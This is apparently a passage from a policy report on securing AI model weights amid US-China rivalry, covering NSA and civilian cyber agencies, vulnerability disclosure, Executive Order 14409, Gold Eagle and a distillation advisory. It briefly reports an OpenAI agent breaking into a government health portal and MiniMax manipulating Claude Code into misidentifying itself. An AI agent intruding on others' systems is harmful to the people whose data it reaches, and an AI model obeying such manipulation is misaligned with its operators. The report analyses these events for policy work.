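Public accounts up to 10 November do not mention weight theft as a subject for the talks. On that day, about a week before the two presidents were to meet again in Shenzhen, Bessent described what he expected from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release, measures to keep humans in command, and the alert channel. Testing practice belongs to the low-risk group of knowledge, and the subjects resemble those RAND had recommended. Discussing how to keep models away from non-state groups would naturally lead to discussing how developers guard them, but neither government has publicly taken that step.

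It is also doubtful that the incident channel would cover a theft. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects it to deal with cases such as an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Several such break-ins have occurred, including an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Secretly copying a weights file causes no such harm immediately. His colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Stealing a model by bribing an engineer fits neither category.

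A government might also hesitate to report a theft to its main suspect, because the report would reveal that its developer's security had failed and perhaps that the government had noticed the theft. But if criminals had stolen a model that could design a pathogen, a warning could help the other country prepare. It would need to include only what the model can do and roughly when it was stolen, so the method of entry could stay secret. Triolo thinks both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. He suggests giving the job to dedicated technical staff, who would also be best placed to start talks about protection if their governments ever wanted to.

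## How agencies separate defensive help from offensive missions

A developer that wants protection from the most capable states will probably need its own government's help, as RAND concluded about SL5. The agencies that know most about state hackers often employ such hackers themselves. So a developer that wants to reassure a rival has to consider who commands the agency, whether it also spies or attacks, what it would learn from the company, and who else may use that knowledge.

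An agency that gives a developer even narrow security advice may see its network plans, records of attempted break-ins, vetting files and unpatched software flaws. The flaws matter most to other countries, because an agency that also runs offensive operations could use them abroad. If the agency can use the developer's best model, it may find many more flaws.

### The NSA's two missions

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects the networks that carry American military and intelligence secrets. For decades, its Information Assurance Directorate did the protective work.

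After Edward Snowden leaked details of NSA surveillance in 2013, President Obama appointed a five-member review group, which published *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* that December. The group proposed turning the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also wanted different people to lead the NSA and Cyber Command, the military command that carries out cyberattacks. It argued that people who have found a way into a foreign network may not want it closed, and that senior managers notice a successful intrusion more readily than years of steady defence. The group also found that outside experts doubted the NSA's commitment to defence.

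Obama kept the joint leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command. In 2016, contrary to the group's proposal, the NSA merged the directorate with its signals intelligence staff, arguing that each would benefit from the other's knowledge. It partly reversed this in 2019 by setting up a Cybersecurity Directorate, which works with companies and publishes warnings. But the new directorate still answers to the NSA's director, a military officer who also commands Cyber Command.

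Some of the distrust goes back to an encryption standard. In 2006 NIST, the civilian standards agency, approved several methods of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The NSA had promoted one of them, and a year later cryptographers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. The *New York Times* reported in 2013, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the method, and NIST later withdrew it. Getting the method from a civilian agency had not protected companies, because the agency had not caught the problem.

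### Four other arrangements

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) inside the Department of Homeland Security in 2018. CISA does not spy abroad or carry out cyberattacks. However, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information lets the department pass companies' threat data to other agencies, including the Defense Department. The law mostly limits those agencies to using the data for cybersecurity and for addressing certain serious crimes.

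Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has its own chief executive and public identity, but it is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which also takes part in offensive operations with the armed forces. A 2008 law allows a British intelligence service to use information it obtained for one of its functions in any of its others. A company that shares confidential information with the NCSC therefore depends on GCHQ's internal rules and any terms it has negotiated to limit how that information is used.

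France separates the work more clearly. Its cyber defence agency, ANSSI, reports to the prime minister through the secretariat for defence and national security, while the intelligence services and the armed forces do the spying and attacking. The separation is incomplete, since ANSSI coordinates with those services during serious attacks, and French law lets designated state services enter an attacker's machines to stop an attack.

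Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher office and became a civilian agency in 1991. It answers to the interior ministry, which also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. In 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org published internal documents indicating that the BSI had helped with the police's surveillance software while publicly distancing itself from it.

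| Agency | Who commands it | Does it spy or attack? | What it may learn from a developer | Who else may use that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSA** | A military officer who also leads Cyber Command | It spies, and it supports Cyber Command's attacks | Traces of attacks, software flaws, early use of models | Its intelligence staff, unless an agreement or rule forbids it |
| **CISA** | A civilian under the homeland security secretary | Neither | Traces of attacks, software flaws | Other federal agencies, for the purposes listed in law |
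| **NCSC** | A civilian under GCHQ's director | GCHQ does both | Traces of attacks, software flaws | The rest of GCHQ, for its legal functions |
| **ANSSI** | A civilian under the prime minister's office | It does not spy, and other services carry out attacks | Traces of attacks, flaws that software makers must report | Other services, mainly when coordinating a response |
| **BSI** | A civilian under the interior ministry | Neither | Traces of attacks, software flaws, incident reports | Police and intelligence services, within legal limits |

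A foreign government can examine these laws and chains of command, so they are better evidence than an agency's description of its own intentions. But it cannot see what officials tell each other, and even CISA and the NSA answer to the same president.

### Repairing a flaw or exploiting it

Suppose a developer's security team finds a flaw in the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on shared servers, and asks the NSA about it. Chinese data centres run the same software. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the repair protects everyone, including China. If the NSA keeps quiet, it gains a way into Chinese servers but leaves American companies exposed. It could also give the developer a private workaround and tell nobody else, which would protect the developer but let the NSA use the flaw the developer reported to attack others.

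Software flaws that agencies keep secret can still become public. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Many organisations had not installed the patch by May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted British hospitals.

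The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in 2017, to decide whether to disclose newly discovered security flaws or keep them secret. An agency that finds a flaw submits it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat normally alerts the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more business days to object. Disputes go to a board that includes the CIA and the Defense Department, as well as the departments of the Treasury, Commerce and State. Its members consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence it would provide. They vote if they cannot agree, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the government reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret.

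The charter makes an exception for agreements with foreign governments or companies, which can restrict what the United States discloses. A nondisclosure agreement meant to protect a developer could therefore also help keep a flaw secret.

Little is known about the results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, in products that Americans made or used. The rest included some that manufacturers had fixed before the NSA told them. The percentage is of little use without knowing how serious each flaw was, since an agency could disclose nine trivial flaws and keep a serious one. In the first public count, covering 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept.

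Britain published a similar process in 2018. It starts from the presumption that disclosure serves the national interest, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the senior committee. The defensive side therefore has more formal influence in the integrated British agency than in the American process.

AI affects the decision by making it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. If r is the chance of this happening in a year, the chance that it happens within n years is

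P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

In a 2017 study for RAND, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated r, the yearly chance that someone else discovers a given flaw, at 5.7% for a stockpile of secret flaws. At that rate, someone else would have a 25% chance of discovering a flaw within five years. If AI tools raised r to 20%, the five-year chance would be 67%, and at 50% it would be 97%. Widely available AI should therefore make hoarding less attractive. Hoarding may still appeal to a government that has the best model first, because for a short time it can find flaws that others cannot.

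The NSA recently urged agencies to upgrade their systems after discoveries by frontier AI companies exposed possible weaknesses in encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It took this defensive step even though it also breaks codes, which gave it some interest in leaving foreign encryption weak. But the companies had already disclosed their findings, so the case doesn't show what the NSA would do with a weakness only it knew about.

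### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 2 requires agencies to strengthen government networks and form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 4 makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

Section 3, which concerns developers most directly, requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA's director and White House officials, among others. The order does not define the threshold. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also help the government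 choose those partners. Under the order's wording, the government gets this access before the partners as well as before the public, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release.

The order rules out a licensing requirement, but developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight (Breaking Defense, 2026). Their freedom to refuse access may also be narrower than it looks. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that in the same month the administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline over security concerns, then relented weeks later.

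The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was already a civilian alternative. It had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The order lists Commerce only as a department to consult. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI a "significant institutional choice". Later that month, Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results, according to his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

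The order's stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft, yet none of its instructions deals with how developers guard their own weights. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, covers help with data centre security. The government must protect the models it receives, under rules on confidentiality, insider risk, use and nondisclosure. But the order leaves open whether "access" means sending questions to a model on the developer's servers or holding a copy of the weights. A copy on a government computer would give spies another place to steal the weights from. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

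It also expects agencies to use the review period to look for both offensive and defensive uses of a model. The test itself may produce weapons, because testers who ask a model to find flaws in real software learn of each flaw it finds at a time when few others can use the model. Testing the model on software written for the purpose would avoid this, but the results may be a poor guide to how it performs on real systems.

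### What the government has done since June

The administration finalised the framework by 3 August, close to the order's deadline, but did not publish it. A White House official confirmed that it was complete but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House also told major developers it would leave open-weight models out of the testing.

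On 10 September the framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish test results or reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to release the framework.

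The NSA's interest goes beyond testing. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models, but he did not name the companies in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). According to Bennet's *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (2026), another aim is to help the NSA acquire the best AI technology faster. Cyber Command has been building systems that let its operators switch between models from any supplier, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

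One officer therefore leads the agency that tests developers' models for hacking ability, the intelligence staff who want to use them, and a command that carries out attacks. An opinion piece, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, argues that the framework's real value to the government is a head start, which could help with both offensive and defensive cyber operations. Nothing published shows that the NSA has used a model submitted for testing in an attack. But the rules that might forbid this are secret, so a cautious rival would have to consider it possible.

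The NSA has also continued ordinary defensive work. In 2023 General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced a centre for AI security (Defense Daily, *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*). In October 2026 the agency's "Super Intelligence Security Center", apparently the same centre under a new name, joined a NIST centre and other agencies in publishing advice on handling AI incidents (NSA, 2026). Anyone abroad can read and use that advice, so it should cause little alarm.

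### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse that the order called for is named Gold Eagle. It had already begun receiving reports of flaws when the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July. The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA. Companies and agencies use AI to search for flaws and send in what they find. Gold Eagle removes duplicates, confirms that the flaws are real, and has engineers from government and industry decide which to repair first. A White House official told The Record that closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help with the search.

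Selected reports then go to VINCE, an older platform. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that VINCE belongs to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988. The center puts whoever finds a flaw in touch with the manufacturer. In August CISA and the Treasury released the software that screens incoming reports, and Executive Gov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* notes that VINCE remains CISA's main tool for disclosure.

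On paper, this is close to the disclosure rule that FIfF wanted states to adopt. Gold Eagle's practical effect is less certain. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), warns that AI may find flaws faster than organisations can repair them. The White House's announcement did not include the number of flaws received or repaired.

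A central list of serious, unrepaired flaws would also be very useful to an attacker. The order gave the NSA a consulting role in forming the clearinghouse, and the Pentagon helps to run it. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the announcement left open, including who may take part, whether all flaws will go to users in the same way, and how long participants may keep findings to themselves. Neither the order nor the announcement mentions the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or bars the NSA and Cyber Command from exploiting a reported flaw before it is repaired. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the programme put the cyber domain on a "wartime footing", a phrase poorly suited to reassuring other countries about a programme for repairing software.

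Gold Eagle's legal basis is fragile as well. Companies that share information rely on the 2015 law for protection from lawsuits, and the law was authorised only until 30 September 2026. A White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

### Separation or integration

Supporters of integration have a strong practical argument, which is that people who break into networks know which defences give them trouble and which look impressive but do nothing. An agency that reads a foreign service's messages may also learn that the service is about to approach a developer's engineer, and can warn the company in time. In January 2020 the NSA publicly reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft, so an integrated agency can at least choose to have a flaw fixed instead of exploiting it.

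Skilled staff are also scarce. The civilian agency CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, and in April 2026 it still had no access to Mythos Preview, though the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre did, according to Axios. If a developer refused the NSA's help on principle, CISA might have too few people to provide that help instead.

A separate defensive agency is easier to trust than one that also runs offensive missions. Companies are more likely to report a break-in if they don't expect the agency to exploit what it learns, so a separate agency may receive more reports even if it has access to fewer secrets. France shows that a large state can separate the two, but nobody has measured whether its agency, ANSSI, protects companies better or worse than the NSA or NCSC would. Separation is also a credible signal of defensive intent to foreign observers, because a government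 that plans to attack through its developers has more to lose from it.

The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because most of the benefit of integration comes from what spies tell defenders, while most of the danger comes from the company's knowledge reaching the spies. A good design would let spies warn defenders but keep the company's knowledge from passing back to the spies.

### Designs for separated help

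A civilian intermediary could stand between the NSA and a developer. It would turn secret intelligence into instructions, such as an internet address to block, and keep the developer's records to itself. CISA could do this if it had enough staff, or Congress could give the work to a research centre such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE and is required by federal rules to avoid conflicts of interest. But the institute's main sponsor is the Pentagon, which a foreign government will notice. The intermediary would also need experts who could question what the NSA supplied, which NIST failed to do with the weakened encryption method.

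The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar role for research centres in model testing. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. Under its proposal, federally funded centres would assess the tests, and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would make the results more credible at home but would do less to reassure a rival, because several of the proposed centres also work for the Pentagon.

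One-way flow is hard to maintain because an agency that sends a warning wants to know whether it was right, and even a simple reply that the developer found the intruder reveals something about the developer's network. The intermediary could withhold company names and send back only a total, such as how many companies found a match that month, but this offers no protection if the warning went to a single developer.

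Limits on use have to cover both the model and the flaws testers find with it. A contract could confine the NSA to testing a model on the developer's own servers, with no copy of the weights, and require it to destroy its access keys when the 30 days end. It could also require testers to report any real flaw to the manufacturer within a fixed time. The CERT Coordination Center has long published flaws, normally 45 days after the first report, even if no fix exists. A similar deadline, counted from when Gold Eagle received a report, would leave an agency little time to exploit the flaw. These terms would need to be public to have any value as a signal, but the current framework is secret.

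An outside auditor could then check for breaches. With access to both sides' records, it could compare the date when a company reported a flaw with the date when an American agency first used it in an operation. If the auditor examines a share s of all operations and an agency has misused reported flaws in k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If the auditor examines one operation in five, it has an 89% chance of exposing an agency that did this ten times, but only a 20% chance of exposing one that did it once. Audits are therefore better at catching repeated breaches than a single important one. Britain offers a partial precedent, where an independent judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees GCHQ's decisions about security flaws.

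These safeguards are hardest to maintain during a serious attack. If a foreign service is already inside a developer's network, the NSA's experts may need to see the raw records at once, and few executives would refuse them. A contract could allow this access for a limited number of days, require a record of everything the agency copied, and ban it from using that material for anything except removing the intruder. A rival would still regard the exception as a loophole, and the developer would have to publish how often the exception was used.

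## Telling protection from intelligence-gathering in the record of cyber operations

A spy agency that warns a developer about an attack may have learned of it by reading traffic on cables it already taps or by breaking into the attackers' computers. Breaking into another party's network to learn about or prevent its attacks is a defensive intrusion. The developer may never find out how the agency learned of the attack, but a foreign government that discovers the intruder has to decide what the intruder wanted.

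### Buchanan's argument

Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applied the security dilemma to hacking between states and concluded that governments could easily get that decision wrong. His argument has three steps.

Attackers need access early because damaging code usually has to be written for one particular system. They must break into that system to study it, and they sometimes build a replica to test the code on. Unlike a missile, which can hit any target in range, the finished code can't easily be used against a different target. A government that wants to be able to disable a rival's power grid in wartime therefore has to break in during peacetime, even if it only wants the ability as a deterrent. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017), a review of Buchanan's book, recounts the book's example of Nitro Zeus, an operation in which American hackers entered Iran's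 financial, transport and air defence systems in case diplomacy over its nuclear programme failed.

Defenders also gain from intrusion. Inside an attacker's network, they can learn which machines it attacks from and block them, and copy its malicious code so that their own systems will recognise it. They may find out whom it plans to attack next, or learn of a previously unknown software flaw it is about to use in time to warn the manufacturer. Buchanan points out that companies cannot legally hack back after a break-in, whereas governments can enter a suspected attacker's network before it has done anything.

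The victim can't tell these purposes apart. An intruder who wants to read an attacker's plans needs at least as much access as one who wants to wipe its disks. Buchanan's examples are the attacks that erased computers at Sony and the oil company Aramco, which required no more access than a defensive intrusion would. An intruder can also change plans after getting in. Officials who find an intruder have to guess its purpose, and their guess will depend on how far they trust the other state, how important the network is and how dangerous they think hacking is in general. If they mistake reconnaissance for the start of an attack, they may strike first.

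Møller's limit at the border gives a clearer rule for armies. It excludes stationing troops in a rival's territory to watch for preparations, which Buchanan notes would be an invasion even if it improved a state's defences. The border is a poorer guide to an intrusion that has so far only copied files, because states have long tolerated spying.

### Five computers used by Chinese hackers

The best-known example of a defensive intrusion comes from a document that Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA called a group of Chinese hackers BYZANTINE CANDOR. According to Buchanan, the agency's defenders wanted to know more about the group and asked its intrusion unit, Tailored Access Operations, for help. The unit got into intermediate machines that the hackers worked through, watched the group from there, and traced it back to five of the computers it used to launch operations.

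On those computers the NSA found biographies of White House officials, other government employees and defence contractors' staff, all of whom it listed as future targets. It also found the source code of the group's new tools and information about the software flaws they exploited. It could feed this material into an automated system that guards American networks. That system can block an attack, slow it down, send back unexpected replies or let the attacker think it has worked. By 2011 the NSA was using it against 28 categories of threat. The system stopped one Chinese attempt against four senior military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, though the information it relied on may have come from elsewhere.

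Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, identifies the hackers as members of the Chinese army. He says American officials neither regard such operations as offensive nor carry them out under the legal authorities for offensive ones. Chinese officials who found the NSA on those five computers would have had little reason to agree, because nothing on the machines showed the legal authority that made the operation defensive in Washington's view. Anyone who can copy a hacking unit's tools can probably also delete them, and other leaked documents describe NSA programmes that use this kind of intelligence to send malicious code back to a target. American officials would be just as alarmed to find foreigners in the NSA's classified networks.

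A developer could benefit from an intrusion like this without hacking anyone itself. If the list of future targets had included engineers at an AI company, the NSA could have warned the company in time. The United States may need such intrusions less than other countries do, because American telecommunications companies give it access to much of the world's internet traffic. A Chinese agency trying to protect DeepSeek's unreleased models would have fewer cables to tap, and so more reason to break into American networks. An American developer that found the agency in its network would almost certainly assume it was there to steal the developer's own weights.

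### Doubts about escalation

*H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018) contains reviews of Buchanan's book and his reply. Jon Lindsay accepted that states constantly break into each other's networks, but doubted that this leads to war. He cited war games in which American officials and officers avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because ordinary weapons seemed to work better. States that had suffered real attacks had done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded covertly. A spy who destroys something also exposes their access, so a government with a good view of its rival has a reason to keep watching quietly.

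Buchanan conceded that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with a military strike, but he gave two cases in which American officials mistook intrusions for something more serious. In the late 1990s, a deputy defence secretary told Congress that Russian spying on unclassified networks meant the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". In 1998, officials feared that intrusions into military systems were the prelude to a crippling attack by Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers and a 20-year-old hacking for fun. Buchanan worries that officials could make a similar mistake when a crisis is already under way. AI agents that break into other people's systems by accident, as OpenAI's did in 2026, could also lead officials to make this mistake.

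Rebecca Slayton, another reviewer in Nye and colleagues, disputed the common belief that cyberspace favours attackers. She argued that the balance depends on the two opponents, since an isolated network in a hostile country is much harder to enter than an ordinary one. She also thought Buchanan's book neglected domestic interests, because military commands that want bigger budgets and companies that sell security both profit from alarm. Buchanan agreed about the balance, but replied that security dilemmas arise from what officials believe, and many believe that attackers have the advantage. If Slayton is right, a developer can improve the balance against its own likely attackers by isolating its weights. On Buchanan's view, that would ease a rivalry only if officials on both sides noticed.

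Nina Kollars asked what happens when the intruder may not be a state. Skilled hackers move in and out of government work, so a victim unsure whom to blame may hold back. Kello also criticised the neglect of independent hackers, but thought they make the dilemma worse. Buchanan answered that states have abilities no individual can match, such as the censorship system that China used to attack the software site GitHub in 2015.

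Joshua Rovner, drawing on a study with Tyler Moore, objected that neither Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian centrifuges, nor the operations Snowden exposed had done the United States much lasting harm. Buchanan replied that Stuxnet had unusual safeguards, so it was a poor case to generalise from, and that spying can also break things. One NSA espionage operation reportedly cut off Syria's internet in 2012. He also listed political harms. China withdrew from joint working groups on cybersecurity, citing the NSA's activities, many countries began requiring companies to store data locally, and American companies reportedly cooperated less with the agency. Rovner thought China's withdrawal might have had other causes. Buchanan says that cause and effect are hard to establish when so much is secret, which weakens his own examples as well as Rovner's.

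In this record, discovered intrusions have led to mistrust and lost cooperation, but not to war. Both are still serious problems for anyone who wants a rival to accept a security programme as harmless. Slayton's summary, in Nye and colleagues, of Buchanan's remedies includes stronger basic defences, trust between the most capable states, and costly signals such as disclosing software flaws. Protecting model weights belongs among the basic defences. A developer that can stop an attack on its own systems gives its government less reason to look for the attacker abroad.

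### A scale from logging to intrusion

Most of a security team's work is very different from hacking a foreign army. The table arranges six activities from the most inward to the most outward, using five markers that an outsider might look for. The order and the markers are inferences from Buchanan's cases and how the activities work.

| Activity | Location | Data collected | Recipient | Persistence | Legal authority |
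|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logging** | The developer's own machines | Who opened which files, and when | Its security team | Continuous, with old records deleted | Ownership of the machines |
| **Staff vetting** | The workforce, with some inquiries outside | Personal histories and foreign contacts | A few security staff | At hiring and at intervals | Employment law and consent |
| **Receiving government warnings** | The developer's office, though the information may come from a foreign network | Suspicious addresses, traces of malicious code | The developer | One warning at a time | The agency's intelligence powers |
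| **Tracing account networks** | The developer's own service | Customers' registrations, payments, timing and questions | Its abuse team, perhaps other companies | As long as a campaign lasts | Terms of use and privacy law |
| **Sharing user data with agencies** | The data leaves the developer | The same records, including foreigners' | Agencies that may also spy | A single report or a permanent feed | A court order or a law on voluntary sharing |
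| **Entering an attacker's systems** | Someone else's machines, often abroad | Plans, tools and private files | Usually an intelligence agency | Possibly years | Powers that only governments have |

If we treat ownership of machines as a border, location separates the bottom row from the others. Location is also the marker where a breach is most likely to leave evidence, because the machine's owner may find the intruder.

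The same data can serve protection or intelligence-gathering, depending on who receives it. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic described 16 million exchanges that Chinese labs had conducted with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, or roughly seven a day if the campaign lasted three months, so few of the accounts would look odd on their own. To find them, a developer has to compare payment details, registration dates and timing across all of its customers, which produces a map of someone's network. The developer needs that map to close the accounts, but an intelligence agency could use it to choose which machines to break into.

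The customers' questions are even more revealing, because a lab that is copying a model asks about what it is trying to build. A record of those questions shows a foreign government's analysts what the lab is working on, which they might otherwise need a spy to discover.

How long an agency has access to a developer's data helps to distinguish assistance with one break-in from a programme of surveillance. Sending the agency the records of 50 accounts after an attempted theft gives it a limited set of data, while a permanent connection to the customer database gives it a continuing source of intelligence. Foreign governments can read the relevant laws but can rarely see how often a developer shares data under them. A developer could publish how many accounts it reported to agencies each year, which agencies received the data and when they had to delete it. The figures would not be very credible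 unless an auditor confirmed them.

A warning may exist only because an agency entered five computers on another continent. Even a developer that only receives warnings and refuses to pass anything back can therefore depend on defensive intrusion.

### The evidence in the distillation advisory

The US government included several of these activities in official advice as part of its campaign against distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar complaints. The White House planned to share what it knew about such campaigns with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

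A much more detailed accusation followed on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations. Their software allegedly switched routes when one failed.

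Some of the claims are specific enough for the American developers to check against their own records. For example, MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

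Other claims are harder to accept as written. The agencies say DeepSeek copied several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 wasn't released until that August. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy, though the agencies mention none in that passage. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. The only source they cite for their claims about these two companies is DeepSeek's technical report, which they use to dispute its stated training cost of $5.6 million.

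The agencies also infer from the scale of the copying that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, but volume alone doesn't establish that. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. The copying could still have been important, because a small set of worked solutions from a stronger model can greatly improve a weaker one late in training.

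The agencies state as fact that the companies copied the models, but say only that this "likely" happened with the Chinese government's knowledge. American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies meant it that way, they saw a 20% to 45% chance that Beijing did not know. SecureWorld finds no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and treats Beijing's awareness as an inference. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes Chinese leaders as tacitly encouraging the practice but not directing it. Encouragement is a stronger charge than knowledge, since a government could know what its companies were doing without having asked for it.

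### Which recommendations also serve intelligence

The agencies recommend that developers detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive and exchange information about them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists further measures, including stronger identity checks and controlled noise added to a model's answers. The possible intelligence uses in the table are inferences.

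| Recommendation | How it protects the model | What it could give an intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate limits and noise in answers** | Copying becomes slower and less accurate | Nothing |
| **Training models to resist manipulation** | Fewer tricks expose the model's restricted reasoning | Almost nothing |
| **Altered answers** | A copied model learns less | Little, though the copier's reaction may show how it tests for countermeasures |
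| **Identity checks** | Banned companies find it harder to open accounts | A register of who uses the model, if an agency can obtain it |
| **Monitoring of accounts** | Coordinated networks become visible | A map of foreign proxies and a view of each lab's plans |
| **Sharing among companies** | Each company sees campaigns spread over several services | Little, if the records stay with the companies |
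| **Sharing with agencies** | An agency can add what it knows from other sources | Addresses and suppliers that it could target |

Identity checks and account monitoring are ordinary commercial precautions, and banks do both. They begin to serve intelligence-gathering when the records go to an agency that is free to use them for other purposes. The agencies, which include the NSA, want information-sharing to include the US government, industry and allied countries. SecureWorld points out that the advisory does not specify who would run the exchange or what legal protection the companies would have. Help Net Security lists internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns among the useful items. Companies could exchange those without customers' names or questions.

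Detection errors make it more important who receives the list of flagged accounts. A hypothetical service has a million heavy users, 1,000 of whom are copying the model. Its detector catches 90% of the copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 copiers and 9,990 innocent customers, so if the developer passes the whole list to an agency, only about 8% of the people on it will be copiers. If the developer first applies a second, independent test of the same accuracy, about 810 copiers and 100 innocent customers remain, and copiers make up 89% of the list. Real tests are rarely independent, because a busy research team can look suspicious in several ways at once.

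Altering answers protects the model by deceiving the user. Developers can make the model reason in less depth, reach a correct answer by a different route or vary its style, or they can switch a suspected copier to a weaker model without notice. According to SecureWorld, the agencies advise secrecy because a copier who knew about the change would find a way around it. Developers should, however, tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change. The method resembles the NSA's practice of letting an attacker think an attack has worked, although it takes place entirely on the developer's own service.

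The suggested changes can weaken an answer without making it false. Deliberately wrong answers would be far more alarming, particularly in code that a foreign company might install in a hospital or a power station. Transfer stations sell cheap access, so they probably serve ordinary programmers as well as the labs, and a developer can't always tell which of them is asking. A developer interested only in protection would give up very little by publicly promising never to insert errors, but outsiders would have trouble checking that it kept the promise.

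### The Chinese responses

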